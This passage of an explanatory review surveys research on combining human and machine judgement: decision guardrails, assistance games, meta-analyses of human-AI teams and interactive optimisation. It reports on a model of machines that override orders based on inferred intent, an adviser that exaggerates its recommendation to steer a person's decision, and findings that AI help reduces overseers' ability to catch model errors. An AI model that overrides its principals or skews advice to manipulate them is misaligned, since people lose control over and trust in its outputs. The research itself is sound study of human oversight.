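Combining the remedies gives a stronger result. If the machine leaves unnamed attributes alone and the person always names the most and least sensitive ones, the process converges to the best state overall, provided that returns diminish and the resource constraint is convex. At each review, the person only needs to recognise what is now scarcest and what is now most plentiful relative to its worth, without ever writing down the full objective.

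This is probably the best theoretical case for involving people in ill-defined problems, but it assumes that they always make those judgements correctly. The model also includes only one person and assumes that the exchange gets started, whereas policymakers and researchers can each wait for the other to move first.

### Guardrails around an algorithm's answer

People often cannot change the objective of software they have bought, but they can refuse answers that look unreasonable. Chen, Hu and Li (2022), in *Algorithmic Decision-Making Safeguarded by Human Knowledge*, analyse a simple version of this. The algorithm recommends a number X_a, the person sets a cap X_h, and the decision is whichever is lower. For example, pricing software recommends $5.10 a gallon, and the petrol station's manager allows no more than $5.00 because a nearby station charges $4.80.

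The cap changes the decision only when it is below the algorithm's recommendation. Its benefit is the loss from the recommendation minus the loss from the cap, averaged over those cases and multiplied by how often they occur. A cap that is never below the true optimum cannot do harm, but a very high one will rarely help.

More data eventually makes an imperfect cap useless. Suppose that a delivery round takes 200 minutes on average, with a standard deviation of 20, and that the software estimates this average from past rounds. The dispatcher, who is slightly optimistic, caps the estimate at 196. The mean squared errors are then:

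| Past rounds on record | Software alone | Software with cap |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 100 | 60 |
| 10 | 40 | 31 |
| 25 | 16 | 20 |
| 100 | 4 | 16 |

The cap helps with up to 17 recorded rounds and does harm from 18 onwards, because the dispatcher's error stays at four minutes while the software's keeps shrinking. Chen and colleagues show that the same happens in general when an algorithm converges on the right answer and the person's knowledge does not improve. They also describe three cases in which the algorithm converges on a wrong answer, so a guardrail can help however much data there is.

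The algorithm may ignore a competitor. Let a station's sales be 20 − 3p + p′, where p is its own price and p′ is its rival's. If the two prices have always moved together, the records look as if sales were 20 − 2p, and the software recommends a price of 5. Suppose the rival now charges 4.50. At a price of 5, the station earns 47.5. If the manager matches the rival, it earns 49.5, close to the maximum of 50.0. Price matching helps when the rival charges between 2.50 and 5. Below 2.50, the manager would do better to keep the software's price.

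The software may also fit the wrong kind of curve. In an example Chen and colleagues plot, each item costs 1 and sales fall exponentially with price, as 10 × exp(−p/3), but the software fits a straight line. The person finds the tested price that earned the most and keeps the software's price between the tested prices on either side of it. With test prices from 1 to 10, this guardrail runs from 4 to 6 and the software's price is about 5.05, so the guardrail leaves that price unchanged.

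It matters more when the tests cover a wider range. With eleven evenly spaced prices from 1 to 25 and many sales at each, the straight line leads to a price of 9.87 and a profit of 3.31. The guardrail lowers the price to 5.80 and raises the profit to 6.94, out of a possible 7.91. But a person who ignored the software and charged the best tested price, 3.40, would earn 7.73, so the guardrail improves on the algorithm without achieving complementarity. Chen and colleagues compare the guarded decision only with the algorithm's, so their conditions cannot rule out this outcome.

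The remaining case is contaminated data. If a faulty clock adds 60 minutes to one recorded round in ten, the software's estimate will settle six minutes too high, at 206 instead of 200. Any cap between 194 and 206 then brings the estimate closer to the truth, and this range widens as the contamination gets worse.

A firm can repair all three defects by adding competitors' prices, fitting a more flexible curve and screening its records for errors. Chen told the Rotman School of Management that business sense combined with algorithms would produce the best outcomes "at least for the next few decades", but the model doesn't support any particular number of years. The model also deals only with missing facts and assumes that the objective, such as profit, is correct. The paper leaves guardrails for fairness or other ethical concerns to future work, and these would still be useful if the algorithm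 had more data.

### Machines that are uncertain about the goal

A designer can build a machine that treats its objective as uncertain, instead of waiting for a person to correct a wrong one. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016) gave this idea its standard form, now usually called an assistance game. A person and a machine act in the same environment and receive the same reward, which depends on parameters that only the person knows, such as how much quiet matters compared with driving time. Both start with the same probabilities for the possible values of these parameters. The shared reward gives the person a reason to teach and the machine a reason to learn, so neither has to be programmed as a separate goal.

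A small example shows how uncertainty can make asking worthwhile. The fastest round takes 212 minutes, and the round that leaves number 14 until the afternoon takes 219. The software assigns a probability of 0.2 that waking the customer there matters, and if it does, it is as bad as 30 minutes of driving. The fastest round is then equivalent to 212 + 0.2 × 30 = 218 expected minutes, slightly better than 219. Asking the courier takes a minute but leads to the right round in either case, which lowers the expected total to 214.4 minutes. Software that assigned a probability of zero would never ask, because by its calculation asking would add a minute and provide no useful information.

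The machine can also learn by watching. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) stresses that what an action reveals depends on the person's whole way of behaving. Suppose a courier who cares about the customer moves number 14 to the afternoon nine times in ten. If an indifferent courier would do so only one time in ten, seeing the change raises the probability that the courier cares from 0.2 to 0.69, and the software should plan the quiet round. If an indifferent courier makes the same change eight times in ten for other reasons, the probability rises only to 0.22, just too low to justify the quiet round's extra seven minutes.

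People can make their actions more informative on purpose. Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues (2018), in *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, found a much faster exact method for solving assistance games, which let them study larger ones. In the solutions, the person chose actions partly to teach the machine, the machine interpreted them that way, and the person ended up better off. Testing whether real people and machines behave like this requires experiments with assistants that do not know the goal.

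Finding the best joint plan is difficult even in theory. With ten possible preferences and five actions each for the person and the assistant, there are about 30 billion pairs of plans. In *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games*, Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026) gave the first efficient learning methods with a guarantee. Over many rounds, the partners' average reward approaches at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63 per cent, of what the best fixed pair of plans would have earned. They also proved that no efficient method can guarantee a larger share, unless a widely held conjecture about computation is false. This is a worst-case limit, and particular games may be much easier.

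Assistance games usually involve one person, so the machine has one goal to discover. *Multi-Principal Assistance Games* (Fickinger, Zhuang and colleagues, 2020) considers a machine that acts for several people with different goals. Impossibility theorems from voting theory then apply, and people may gain by misrepresenting what they want. Exaggerating becomes less attractive if they have to show their preferences through choices that require them to give something up. This may reduce misrepresentation, but it does not remove the disagreement that Rittel and Webber considered central to public planning.

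### When inferring intent beats following orders

If a machine can infer what a person wants, acting on that inference might work better than following the person's instructions. Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2017), in *Should Robots be Obedient?*, study a person who knows the goal but sometimes gives poor orders. The better an order serves the goal, the more likely the person is to give it. The machine sees each order and can follow it or do something else. The value of an action is a weighted sum of its features, such as driving time and noise, and the machine estimates the weights from past orders.

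With a correct model, a machine that acts on its best estimate does at least as well on average as one that always obeys. The two are equal only if the person never gives a poor order. The advantage comes from combining many imperfect orders, which together can reveal the weights more accurately than the latest order alone. The machine must sometimes disobey to gain any advantage, and in the long run it follows only the orders that are actually best. When the person is more erratic, the eventual advantage is larger, but the machine takes longer to learn.

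The result can reverse when the machine's model lacks a feature the person cares about. Milli and colleagues ran simulations with ten available actions and ten features. Machines whose models lacked some of the features obeyed less than they should have, and could do worse than a machine that obeyed every order. Machines whose models had extra, irrelevant features obeyed more than a machine with a correct model would have, but still eventually reached the full advantage.

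The courier's request shows why. If the software's model includes only driving time, it cannot explain an order to take the 219-minute round. That round is neither the shortest nor the longest available, so no weight on driving time, positive or negative, makes it the best choice. The software can only treat the order as a mistake and send the courier on the 212-minute round. If the model also included the hour at which each customer is served, the software could learn the preference from the same order, even if it started with no information about whether the hour mattered.

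This gives designers a reason to list more features than they think they need. If the machine can learn the weight of each feature, an unneeded one takes some time to rule out, but the machine will eventually learn from the orders that its weight is zero. A fixed reward for the wrong thing is much more dangerous because the machine can't correct it this way.

Milli and colleagues also propose a test for missing features. The machine obeys its first ten orders and checks, for each one, whether any weights would have made that order the best choice. If the list of features is complete, such weights should nearly always exist. If they often don't, the machine keeps obeying. In the simulations, this rule improved results when features were missing and did not worsen them in the long run when none were. The machine estimates the weights by picking those that make the observed orders most probable.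 With this simple method, a wrong assumption about how erratic the person is does not change the machine's choices.

This model assumes that people's errors are random and that each round is independent of the last, but real mistakes can persist. A courier who is wrong about a short cut would give the same bad order every day, and the machine would learn a preference that the courier does not have. Milli and colleagues conclude that machines should eventually decide when to follow orders but should lean towards obedience for now, because the machines' models of people are almost certainly wrong.

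### Advice that people only partly follow

Most optimisers in workplaces give advice, and people follow some of it. Grand-Clément and Pauphilet (2022), in *The Best Decisions Are Not the Best Advice*, show that this partial adherence changes what an algorithm should recommend. In their model, a person makes a sequence of decisions. At each step, the person follows the algorithm with probability q and otherwise follows their established way of working, called the baseline.

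Their central example fits a doctor who could start a patient on a new treatment. The algorithm recommends starting it and then managing it in a particular way. The doctor's usual practice is to avoid the treatment, and their habits would lead them to manage it badly. When each step counts half as much as the one before, usual practice is worth 0.50 and the algorithm's plan, followed completely, is worth 0.55. If the doctor follows each recommendation with probability q, the result is worth

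0.50 + q(q − 0.95).

A doctor who follows nine tenths of the advice gets 0.455, less than one who ignores all of it, and a doctor who follows half gets 0.275. The advice puts the patient in a state where only more of the same advice would help, and the doctor's usual practice was not meant for that state. The algorithm should recommend usual practice unless the doctor follows more than 95 per cent of its recommendations. Grand-Clément and Pauphilet can make the loss from ignoring partial adherence as large as they like by changing the numbers in the example.

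Mixing the algorithm's plan with the doctor's usual practice can also help. In another version of the example, the doctor's habit after treatment begins is better than the algorithm's plan. Following half the advice is then worth 0.775, more than either the full plan or usual practice. This complementarity is possible only because neither the plan nor usual practice was optimal.

To find the best advice, the algorithm replaces the outcome of each recommendation with a weighted average of the recommended action's outcome (weight q) and the baseline's outcome (weight 1 − q), then solves the problem in the usual way. Grand-Clément and Pauphilet prove that this advice never leaves the person worse off than the baseline, and that its value never falls as q rises. The same advice is also best if the person departs from it in the most damaging way possible, as long as they give it a weight of at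 least q at each step.

The best decision is also the best advice, and needs no adjusting, if decisions are independent of each other, as when a clinic sees a series of unrelated patients, or if q is close enough to 1. In a simulated problem about when to repair a machine, with a baseline of never repairing it, the threshold for q was 0.88. At lower levels of adherence, unadjusted advice lost up to 13.34 per cent of the achievable return. With a more sensible baseline of repairing the machine once it had broken down, the largest loss was about 4 per cent.

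*Strategically Linked Decisions in Long-Term Planning and Reinforcement Learning* (2025) instead proposes grouping recommendations that depend on each other. Planning software might recommend that a driver start in the north only because the driver can then take the ring road south before traffic builds up. A driver who accepts the start but not the ring road is worse off, so the software should offer the two together. In 100 randomly generated problems, letting people adopt any subset of the recommendations sometimes made results worse. An all-or-nothing package was safe but helped little unless people accepted many changes at once. Grouping only the linked recommendations was also safe, and it helped people who wanted to change little.

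An adviser may instead exaggerate. In *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* (2026), a person averages the advice with their own prior view and perhaps with a recommendation from their own AI assistant. If the person starts from 180 and gives the advice twice as much weight as that prior view, an adviser who wants a decision of 200 should recommend 210, since (180 + 2 × 210) / 3 = 200. The adviser should also adjust its advice to offset the recommendation it expects from the person's assistant. *Learning Recommendations under Imperfect Human Compliance with Record-Level Differential Privacy* (2026) states the problem more generally, for car speeds, thermostats and irrigation. The person's action follows a probability distribution that depends on the recommendation and the situation, and the recommender takes this into account.

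These methods measure the outcome by the adviser's objective, so they treat departures from the advice as obstacles. That is reasonable when people depart from it out of habit or distrust. But when people depart from it because the objective omits a constraint, these methods can work against that constraint. For example, if the courier always left number 14 until the afternoon, the software could look for a recommendation that still resulted in a morning delivery.

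## Laboratory experiments on combining human and machine judgement

Theory describes what an ideal team could gain, but a real team's gain depends on how people respond to an algorithm's answers. Researchers have run hundreds of experiments on this. Participants typically work through a series of short problems, and for each one they see an algorithm's answer before giving their final answer. The experimenters usually compare the final answer with a known correct one.

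### The average over 106 experiments

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, combined the results of 106 of these experiments, published between January 2020 and June 2023. They included only experiments that measured the person alone, the AI alone and the two together. This let them test for complementarity, which they call synergy, as well as augmentation. Many experiments had several conditions or measures, giving 370 results in total.

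Some experiments measured accuracy and others the size of errors or the quality of a text. To put them on one scale, Vaccaro and colleagues converted each result to an effect size called Hedges' g:

g = J × (mean of the combination − mean of the baseline) / s

Here s is the standard deviation of the scores, and J is a factor slightly below 1 that corrects for an upward bias in small samples.

Compared with the better of the two partners working alone, the combination had an average effect size g of −0.23 (95 per cent confidence interval −0.39 to −0.07). If the better partner scores 80 per cent and the standard deviation s is 10 percentage points, the combination scores about 77.7 per cent. Compared with the person alone, the average g was 0.64 (0.53 to 0.74). AI therefore helped people on average, but using the stronger partner alone would have produced higher measured scores on average.

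The gain over people alone may be somewhat exaggerated, because smaller experiments reported larger gains, a pattern that often appears when studies with disappointing results go unpublished. Vaccaro and colleagues found no such pattern in the comparison with the better partner. The results also varied greatly, and about 98 per cent of the variation came from something other than sampling error, so the average is a poor guide to how any particular team will perform.

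### Deciding, creating and being better alone

Two features of the experiments accounted for part of this variation:

| Experiments | Average g against the better partner | 95 per cent interval |
|---|---|---|
| Deciding | −0.27 | −0.44 to −0.10 |
| Creating | 0.19 | −0.09 to 0.48 |
| Person better alone | 0.46 | 0.28 to 0.66 |
| AI better alone | −0.54 | −0.71 to −0.37 |

In deciding tasks, participants chose from a fixed set of options, such as "genuine" or "fake", while in creating tasks they produced something open-ended. The difference between the two kinds of task was statistically significant, but the gain on creating tasks was not, since it rested on only 34 results. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that creating involves much routine work that an AI can do once a person has supplied the idea, whereas in most deciding tasks the person and the AI each made the whole decision. Drawing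 up a timetable is arguably more like creating than deciding, but 34 results are weak evidence for expecting a gain there.

Results differ much more by whether the people or the AI were better alone. In one set of experiments, participants from the same pool used the same interface and an AI that was right 73 per cent of the time. In spotting fake hotel reviews, people alone were right 55 per cent of the time and people with the AI 69 per cent, which was worse than the AI alone. In identifying birds, people alone were right 81 per cent of the time and people with the AI 90 per cent, which was better than either alone.

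Vaccaro and colleagues think that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the AI. For numerical estimates, a fixed habit could produce the same pattern without any such judgement. Suppose people always give their own estimate 70 per cent of the weight, and their errors are unrelated to the AI's. If the standard deviation of the errors is 1 for the person and 2 for the AI, the variance of the combined error is 0.49 × 1 + 0.09 × 4 = 0.85, which is lower than the person's own variance of 1. If the standard deviations are swapped, so that the AI is the better partner, the combined variance is 2.05, about twice the AI's. The bird experiment is harder to explain this way, because participants chose between labels and could reach 90 per cent only by following the AI on the right pictures.

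Many studies have tested showing people the AI's confidence or an explanation of its answer, but neither made a significant difference on average. Dividing the work in advance, so that the person and the AI each did the sub-tasks that suited them, looked more promising (g = 0.22), but only three experiments had tried it and the confidence interval ran from −0.42 to 0.87.

### Newer AI systems

The AI systems in these experiments are now old, and most were not generative. The results already showed some sign of change within the period. *Confirmation bias* (2025) points out that Vaccaro and colleagues found no overall effect in either direction when they looked only at studies from 2022 and 2023.

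That trend does not continue in a newer synthesis. In *AutoAnalysis*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) had AI agents search for experiments that used generative AI, extract the figures and rerun the analysis as new papers came out. By October 2026 the agents had collected 1,955 results from 420 papers. On average, people working with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.53) but worse than the better of the two partners alone (g = −0.35, with an interval from −0.52 to −0.18). This interval overlaps with the earlier one, so there is no good reason to think the loss has grown, but generative AI has not removed it.

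Only 171 of the 1,955 results came from experiments that also tested the AI alone. Most researchers in this field still do not make this comparison, which is needed to show whether the person added anything. The collection also leaves out unpublished work, and because peer review takes time, many of the models in it were probably well behind the best available in October 2026. To check the agents' reliability, a model from another company reviewed random samples of their work. Its decisions matched theirs in 90 per cent of cases at the first screening and 83 per cent at the full reading, and it found no wrong means, standard deviations or sample sizes in 30 papers.

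Experiments in which people and AI handled different parts of the task had better results by both standards. These experiments also differed from the others in other ways, so Vaccaro and colleagues treat the benefit of dividing the work as a hypothesis to test in controlled trials.

*Quantifying Human-AI Synergy* (2026) reports that people improved by 16 to 24 percentage points when they worked with AI. The paper calls this synergy, but it is augmentation, because the comparison is with the person working alone. People gained even from a weak model that scored below the typical person, and even on problems that the AI could not solve by itself. Skill at working with AI was only moderately correlated with skill at solving problems alone, so the ranking of participants changed when they had help.

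### Whether participants could learn

People can learn when to trust an adviser only if they find out how good the advice was. In *Fostering human learning is crucial for boosting human–AI synergy*, Berger, Burton and colleagues (2025) re-examined the 74 papers behind the original meta-analysis and recorded what chances participants had to learn. The typical experiment had one session of 30 problems, with no practice and no feedback on whether an answer was right. Only ten papers included any condition with feedback.

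The average g against the better partner was 0.12 when participants received feedback and −0.17 when they did not. The gap was wider when the AI also explained its answers, with a g of 0.30 with feedback and −0.31 without it. One plausible reading is that explanations make advice more persuasive whether or not it is right, and that only feedback lets people learn which explanations to believe.

The evidence for this is tentative. The interval for explanations with feedback, based on 24 results, runs from −0.18 to 0.48. No experiment assigned feedback at random, so the experiments with feedback may have differed in other ways. Berger and colleagues note that most papers reported only average performance over a whole session, which would hide any improvement towards the end.

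### A photograph that only people could see

In most of these experiments, the person and the AI had the same evidence. Hemmer and colleagues ran an experiment to find out what happens when the person has something extra. Participants estimated the prices of 15 houses. An AI model had learned to predict prices from the street, the city, the size and the numbers of bedrooms and bathrooms. Each participant gave an estimate, saw the AI's prediction with a range of uncertainty, and then gave a final figure. About half of the 101 participants also saw a photograph of each house and knew that the AI had not had access to it. The average errors, in dollars, were:

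| | Without photograph | With photograph |
|---|---|---|
| Person alone | 251,282 | 200,510 |
| AI alone | 163,080 | 163,080 |
| Person with AI | 160,095 | 148,009 |

The combination beat the AI by about $15,000 when people had the photograph, a statistically significant difference, but its advantage without the photograph was too small to distinguish from chance. In both groups, people working alone did worse than the AI, and they were still considerably worse with the photograph. In the meta-analysis, combinations usually did worse than the AI alone when the AI was the better partner, but here people's private information was enough to produce a gain.

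Participants who saw the photograph would have reduced the AI's error by $61,970 if they had always picked the closer of the two estimates. They achieved 45 per cent of this reduction but added back almost $12,800 of error, largely by moving away from the AI's figure on houses where it had been closer. Participants without the photograph could have reduced the error by $42,995 and achieved only 34 per cent of that. The photograph therefore increased the possible reduction and also seems to have helped people achieve a larger share of it.

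In a second experiment, Hemmer and colleagues gave both partners the same information and varied which mistakes the AI made. Participants sorted 15 distorted pictures into 16 categories, such as dog or airplane, with help from one of two AI models. Both models were wrong on about 27 per cent of the pictures, but the researchers had trained one of them to do well on pictures that people find difficult. People working alone were wrong about 30 per cent of the time. Their error rate fell to 24.7 per cent with the ordinary model and to 14.6 per cent with the one trained on difficult pictures.

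This striking difference between two equally accurate advisers is what one would expect from the correlation condition. But the models were equally accurate partly because the researchers chose 15 pictures on which the two scored the same and made different errors. On the full set of test pictures, the complementary model was wrong 33.75 per cent of the time and the ordinary one 26.66 per cent. An organisation that wanted a complementary model might therefore have to accept a less accurate one.

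### Why averaging wastes private information

The house-price experiment does not explain why people used less than half of what they had. One reason may be that they treat the algorithm's answer as a second opinion and settle on an answer between it and their own.

Suppose a café has to forecast demand for sandwiches. The algorithm forecasts ordinary trade perfectly from the weather and the day of the week. The manager is worse at judging ordinary trade but knows whether a coach party has booked, which adds 40 sandwiches. On Monday there is no coach, and the manager overestimates ordinary trade at 120. On Tuesday there is a coach, and the manager underestimates ordinary trade at 80 and adds 40, for a total forecast of 120 again.

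| | Monday, no coach | Tuesday, coach | Average error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actual demand | 100 | 140 | |
| Algorithm's forecast | 100 | 100 | 20 |
| Manager's forecast | 120 | 120 | 20 |
| Half-and-half average | 110 | 110 | 20 |
| Algorithm's forecast plus 40 for a coach | 100 | 140 | 0 |

Averaging doesn't help here, and no other fixed weight between 0 and 1 would do better, because each would give the same forecast on both days. The manager should have left the algorithm's figure alone on Monday and added the full 40 on Tuesday. A fixed weight changes the forecast even when the manager has nothing to add, and it discards part of any correction the manager does make. Even if the manager judged ordinary trade perfectly and forecast 140 on Tuesday, a half-and-half average would be 120, which is 20 sandwiches too few for the coach party.

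Balakrishnan, Ferreira and Tong (2026), in *Human-Algorithm Collaboration with Private Information*, found that people tend to average their own predictions with an algorithm's, using a fairly constant weight whether or not they have anything to add. In their online experiment, participants predicted demand for 20 products after seeing the algorithm's predictions, and sometimes had valuable information that the algorithm lacked. They stayed too close to the algorithm when their information was valuable and moved too far from it when it was not. Balakrishnan and colleagues estimate that this increased prediction error by 20 to 61 per cent.

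They then tested two remedies in separate experiments. Telling participants which facts the algorithm used, but not how it used them, reduced prediction error by 25 per cent. In the café, this would mean telling the manager that the forecast already includes the weather but not group bookings. The other remedy steered participants towards using only their private information to decide how far to depart from the algorithm, instead of weighing the two forecasts, and reduced error by 34 per cent.

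Neither remedy requires people to understand the algorithm, which is useful because many algorithms are hard to explain. However, someone must know what the algorithm leaves out. This is easy to determine for a demand forecast with a list of inputs, but would be harder for a large language model, which may have learned a relevant fact from almost anywhere.

### Asking for the adjustment instead of the forecast

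A firm could also let the algorithm make the final forecast, with the manager's judgement as one input. The result then depends on what the firm asks the manager. Ibrahim, Kim and Tong (2021), in *Eliciting Human Judgment for Prediction Algorithms*, compared two ways of asking. The firm can ask for a direct forecast, such as how many sandwiches customers will want, or for a private information adjustment, which is how much the algorithm should change its forecast because of things it has not taken into account.

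In the café, the manager answers 120 to the direct question on both days, so no algorithm could work out from those answers when the coach was coming. The manager's answers to the other question are 0 and 40. If the manager judged ordinary trade perfectly, the two questions would be equally good, because the algorithm could subtract its own forecast of 100 from the manager's 140 to get the 40.

Ibrahim and colleagues proved a general version of this. Asking people for the adjustment makes predictions more accurate when they make random errors, but has no advantage when they are perfectly consistent. The advantage grows as people become more erratic in handling facts the algorithm already has, and shrinks as they become more erratic in handling the private facts. Their experiments with students and online workers supported these conclusions.

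This is an input adjustment, whereas Balakrishnan and colleagues studied people who made the final decision. The two studies still lead to similar advice. People should spend their effort on what the algorithm lacks, because they mostly add noise when they redo its work.

### From an estimate to an order

Often a firm needs a decision, not a forecast. The café has to order its sandwiches before it knows the demand, and the best order depends on how uncertain the demand is and what each kind of mistake costs. Operations researchers call this the newsvendor problem. If each missing sandwich costs the café an amount c_u in lost profit and each unsold one costs c_o, the best order is the smallest quantity q for which

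P(demand ≤ q) ≥ c_u / (c_u + c_o).

Managers find this rule difficult to apply because it requires a whole probability distribution, not just a best guess. The FIND method, which Flicker introduced in *Managerial Insight and "Optimal" Algorithms*, lets the manager supply the best guess and uses records of past forecasts to build the distribution around it.

In a simplified example, a sandwich costs the café $2, sells for $3 and is worthless the next day, so c_u is 1, c_o is 2 and the ratio is one third. The manager estimates demand at 140. When the manager gave that estimate in the past, demand was 110, 120, 130, 140 or 150, equally often. The smallest quantity that covers demand at least a third of the time is 120. Ordering 120 gives an expected profit of $114, compared with $104 for ordering 140. The method uses the manager's knowledge of the coach party, corrects for the manager's tendency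 to overestimate demand and accounts for the thin margin, without requiring the manager to think about probabilities.

Flicker compared FIND with other ways of setting the order in eight experiments, and FIND did best across a broad range of conditions. Four of the experiments presented the private information as pictures, colours or musical tones instead of numbers, to imitate the vague signals that managers pick up at work, and FIND did equally well in these. FIND needs records of past forecasts, so it suits repeated decisions better than a single large one.

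### When people and models make the same mistakes

Professional training does not necessarily protect people from misusing advice. Agarwal, Moehring, Rajpurkar and Salz studied radiologists who had AI help, in a working paper quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Against human-AI collaboration* (2023). The radiologists gave the AI's information too little weight compared with their own, and ignored the overlap between what they had seen and what the AI had based its prediction on. Unless someone could correct these mistakes, the best arrangement was to give most cases to either a radiologist or the AI alone, and rarely to both.

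In the demand experiments, the researchers made sure the person had something new to contribute. Outside the laboratory, people and AI models may draw on much the same evidence. *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty* compared forecasts by people and by OpenAI's GPT-5 on two collections of questions. The correlation between human and GPT-5 errors was 0.963 on ForecastBench, which covers future events and statistics, and 0.216 on predictions of the results of 43 social science survey experiments.

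Improbable events cause some of this correlation, because every sensible forecaster is wrong about them in the same direction. The correlation still leaves little room for improvement. On ForecastBench, statistically recalibrating the human forecasts reduced their mean squared error from 0.514 to 0.154. Adding the model's forecasts, using a cautious rule for people who do not know how good the model is, left the error at 0.154.

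The researchers also tried to make the model more useful by changing its instructions, for instance by asking it to predict and correct human errors. Most of the new instructions made little difference. Telling the model to reason as a contrarian lowered the correlation to 0.498 on ForecastBench and to −0.338 on the survey experiments, the only negative value. Yet on the survey experiments, the combined forecast had a mean squared error only about 6 per cent below that of the recalibrated human forecasts. The contrarian model was also less accurate than the ordinary one on those questions, so it differed from people partly because it made new errors.

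### Help that removes useful disagreement

The help people receive can also make their errors more like the model's. For *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026) collected 35,613 judgements from 416 people on 3,957 questions, such as whether an AI agent's plan was unsafe or whether a model was being deceptive. They chose tasks that models found difficult and used the most common answer among three people as the human answer.

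Without help, people answered 62.5 per cent of the questions correctly, and Anthropic's Sonnet model answered 65.3 per cent correctly. The people were right and Sonnet was wrong on 12.7 per cent of the questions, so someone who could always tell whose answer to use would have reached 78 per cent. Pairing Sonnet with Google's Gemini in the same way would have produced a smaller gain, because the two models' errors were more alike than Sonnet's and the people's.

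The researchers then gave people two kinds of help. In one version, Sonnet offered three candidate answers in random order, each with a short argument. In the other, Gemini split the question into parts and filled in the ones it was confident about. Overall accuracy barely changed, at 61.7 per cent with the candidates and 64.5 per cent with the parts. But the distribution of correct answers changed a lot:

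| | No help | With help |
|---|---|---|
| Candidates: accuracy when Sonnet was wrong | 36.7% | 20.6% |
| Parts: accuracy when Gemini was wrong | 36.2% | 21.8% |

When the model was right, people's accuracy rose by 7.3 points with the candidates and 11.5 points with the parts. But people also became more likely to be wrong where the model was wrong. With the candidates, the share of all questions on which a person could have corrected Sonnet fell from 12.7 per cent to about 7 per cent. This is a poor trade-off for oversight, since the person is there to catch the model's errors. On detailed unsafe plans, accuracy fell from 89.7 per cent to 81.2 per cent with the candidates and 84.9 per cent with the parts.

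Two results suggest why. On one set of questions about deception, when Sonnet's top answer was wrong but another candidate was right, people who picked one of the candidates chose the right one only 11 per cent of the time. On questions about cultural knowledge, Gemini had already filled in 96 per cent of the parts, so people were mostly checking its work. Shi and colleagues caution that they did not design the comparison to isolate the effect of the help. The comparison also covers only two methods, each with one model.

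They also had software choose between the human answer and the model's, usually by comparing confidence. Across 260 set-ups, the best rule for each set-up still averaged 0.3 points below the better partner, because confidence was too weak a guide. Given one right and one wrong answer, Sonnet's stated confidence was higher for the right one 73 per cent of the time, and agreement among the three people was higher for the right one 64 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent by chance.

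### Pooling independent diagnoses

A study in which doctors and AI models never saw each other's answers produced much better results. The Max Planck Society's *Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses* describes how Nikolas Zöller and colleagues compared the answers of medical professionals with those of five AI models on more than 2,100 written descriptions of patients with known diagnoses. They then pooled the answers, over 40,000 diagnoses in total, to simulate different kinds of groups.

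Groups of AI models beat 85 per cent of the individual diagnosticians. Adding one model to a group of people, or one person to a group of models, still made the group noticeably more accurate, and groups with several of each did best. People often had the right diagnosis when the models failed. Because people and models answered independently, their answers still differed when they were pooled. The help in Shi and colleagues' study seems to have removed many such differences before pooling.

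The advantage was greatest on open-ended questions with many possible diagnoses. Suppose two diagnosticians are each right 60 per cent of the time and err independently. On a yes-or-no question, an answer they agree on is right 0.36 / (0.36 + 0.16), or 69 per cent, of the time. If wrong answers are spread evenly over ten possibilities, they rarely give the same wrong answer, and an answer they agree on is right 96 per cent of the time. Agreement among several people and several models can therefore identify the right answer without anyone having to judge whom to trust, whereas one person and one model who disagree have no majority to follow.

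Pooling suits planning less well than diagnosis, because two good timetables may schedule almost no lessons at the same times. The study also used written cases rather than patients in a clinic, and it did not cover treatment, where a patient's wishes would matter as well as the facts.

### Known answers, short tasks and lay participants

Most of these experiments scored people against a correct answer, such as a listing price or an established diagnosis, and those with open-ended tasks used a measure of quality the researchers had chosen. They can therefore show whether people contribute facts or skill, but they provide little evidence about missing constraints. The original meta-analysis also included only tasks that the person and the AI could each do alone. This excludes much planning work, such as scheduling a hundred buses, which few people could do without a computer.

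The tasks were short. Participants in Hemmer and colleagues' experiment valued 15 houses in about half an hour and learned the true price only for two practice houses. Someone who valued houses every week would have time to notice where the software tended to go wrong.

Many participants were members of the public working online for a small fee. In *AutoAnalysis*, these workers gained less from AI than other participants did, although the earlier meta-analysis found no significant difference between types of participant. Expertise could also change whether the person or the AI does better alone. An estate agent might well have beaten an AI that had only the address, the size and the number of rooms, and combinations in the meta-analysis tended to succeed when the person alone did better than the AI. Managers who override algorithms usually have more private information than these participants,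 but they seldom find out what would have happened if they had accepted the algorithm's answer.

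## Experiments in which people steer a search algorithm

Interactive optimisation lets a planner change the plan and have the software search again, whereas participants in most forecasting experiments see the algorithm's answer only once. Mitsubishi Electric's research laboratory in Cambridge, Massachusetts, began testing this approach in 2000 under the name human-guided search.

Many heuristics take a complete plan, try small changes and keep the ones that improve it. They eventually reach a local minimum, a plan that no small change improves, although a very different plan might be better. In *Human-Guided Simple Search*, Anderson, Anderson and colleagues (2000) had the computer only find local minima, while a person chose promising regions for it to search and helped it escape when it got stuck.

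### A session at the routing table

In *Investigating Human-Computer Optimization* (2001), Scott, Lesh and Klau studied a system for planning deliveries by trucks of limited capacity to 100 customers, each with a set time window. The cost of a plan depends on the number of trucks and the distance they drive. The software runs for hours beforehand to produce a starting plan. A projector then shows the plan on a whiteboard lying flat on a table, with each truck's route in a different colour.

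Suppose the user notices that two routes overlap and that one truck is half empty. The user gives the customers on the full truck high mobility, those on the half-empty truck medium mobility and everyone else low mobility. The algorithm may move only high-mobility customers, and only to routes that have no low-mobility customers. It tries single moves, then pairs, then sets of three, and shows the best saving so far. When the saving stops growing, the user halts the run and the software makes the best change it has found.

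If the search finds no better plan, the user can move some customers by hand, which usually makes the plan worse for a while. The user may then freeze those customers in their new places, so that the algorithm cannot move them back, and search again. If that fails too, the user returns to an earlier plan. Klau, Lesh and colleagues observed in *Human-Guided Tabu Search* (2002) that most such attempts fail, but a series of them often produces a new best plan.

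Narrowing the search lets the algorithm search more deeply. With 11 trucks, each of the 100 customers could move to any of ten other routes. That gives 1,000 single moves and about 166 million sets of three moves. If the user frees only 20 customers on three routes, there are 40 single moves and fewer than 10,000 sets of three, which a computer can check quickly.

### Guided and unaided runs

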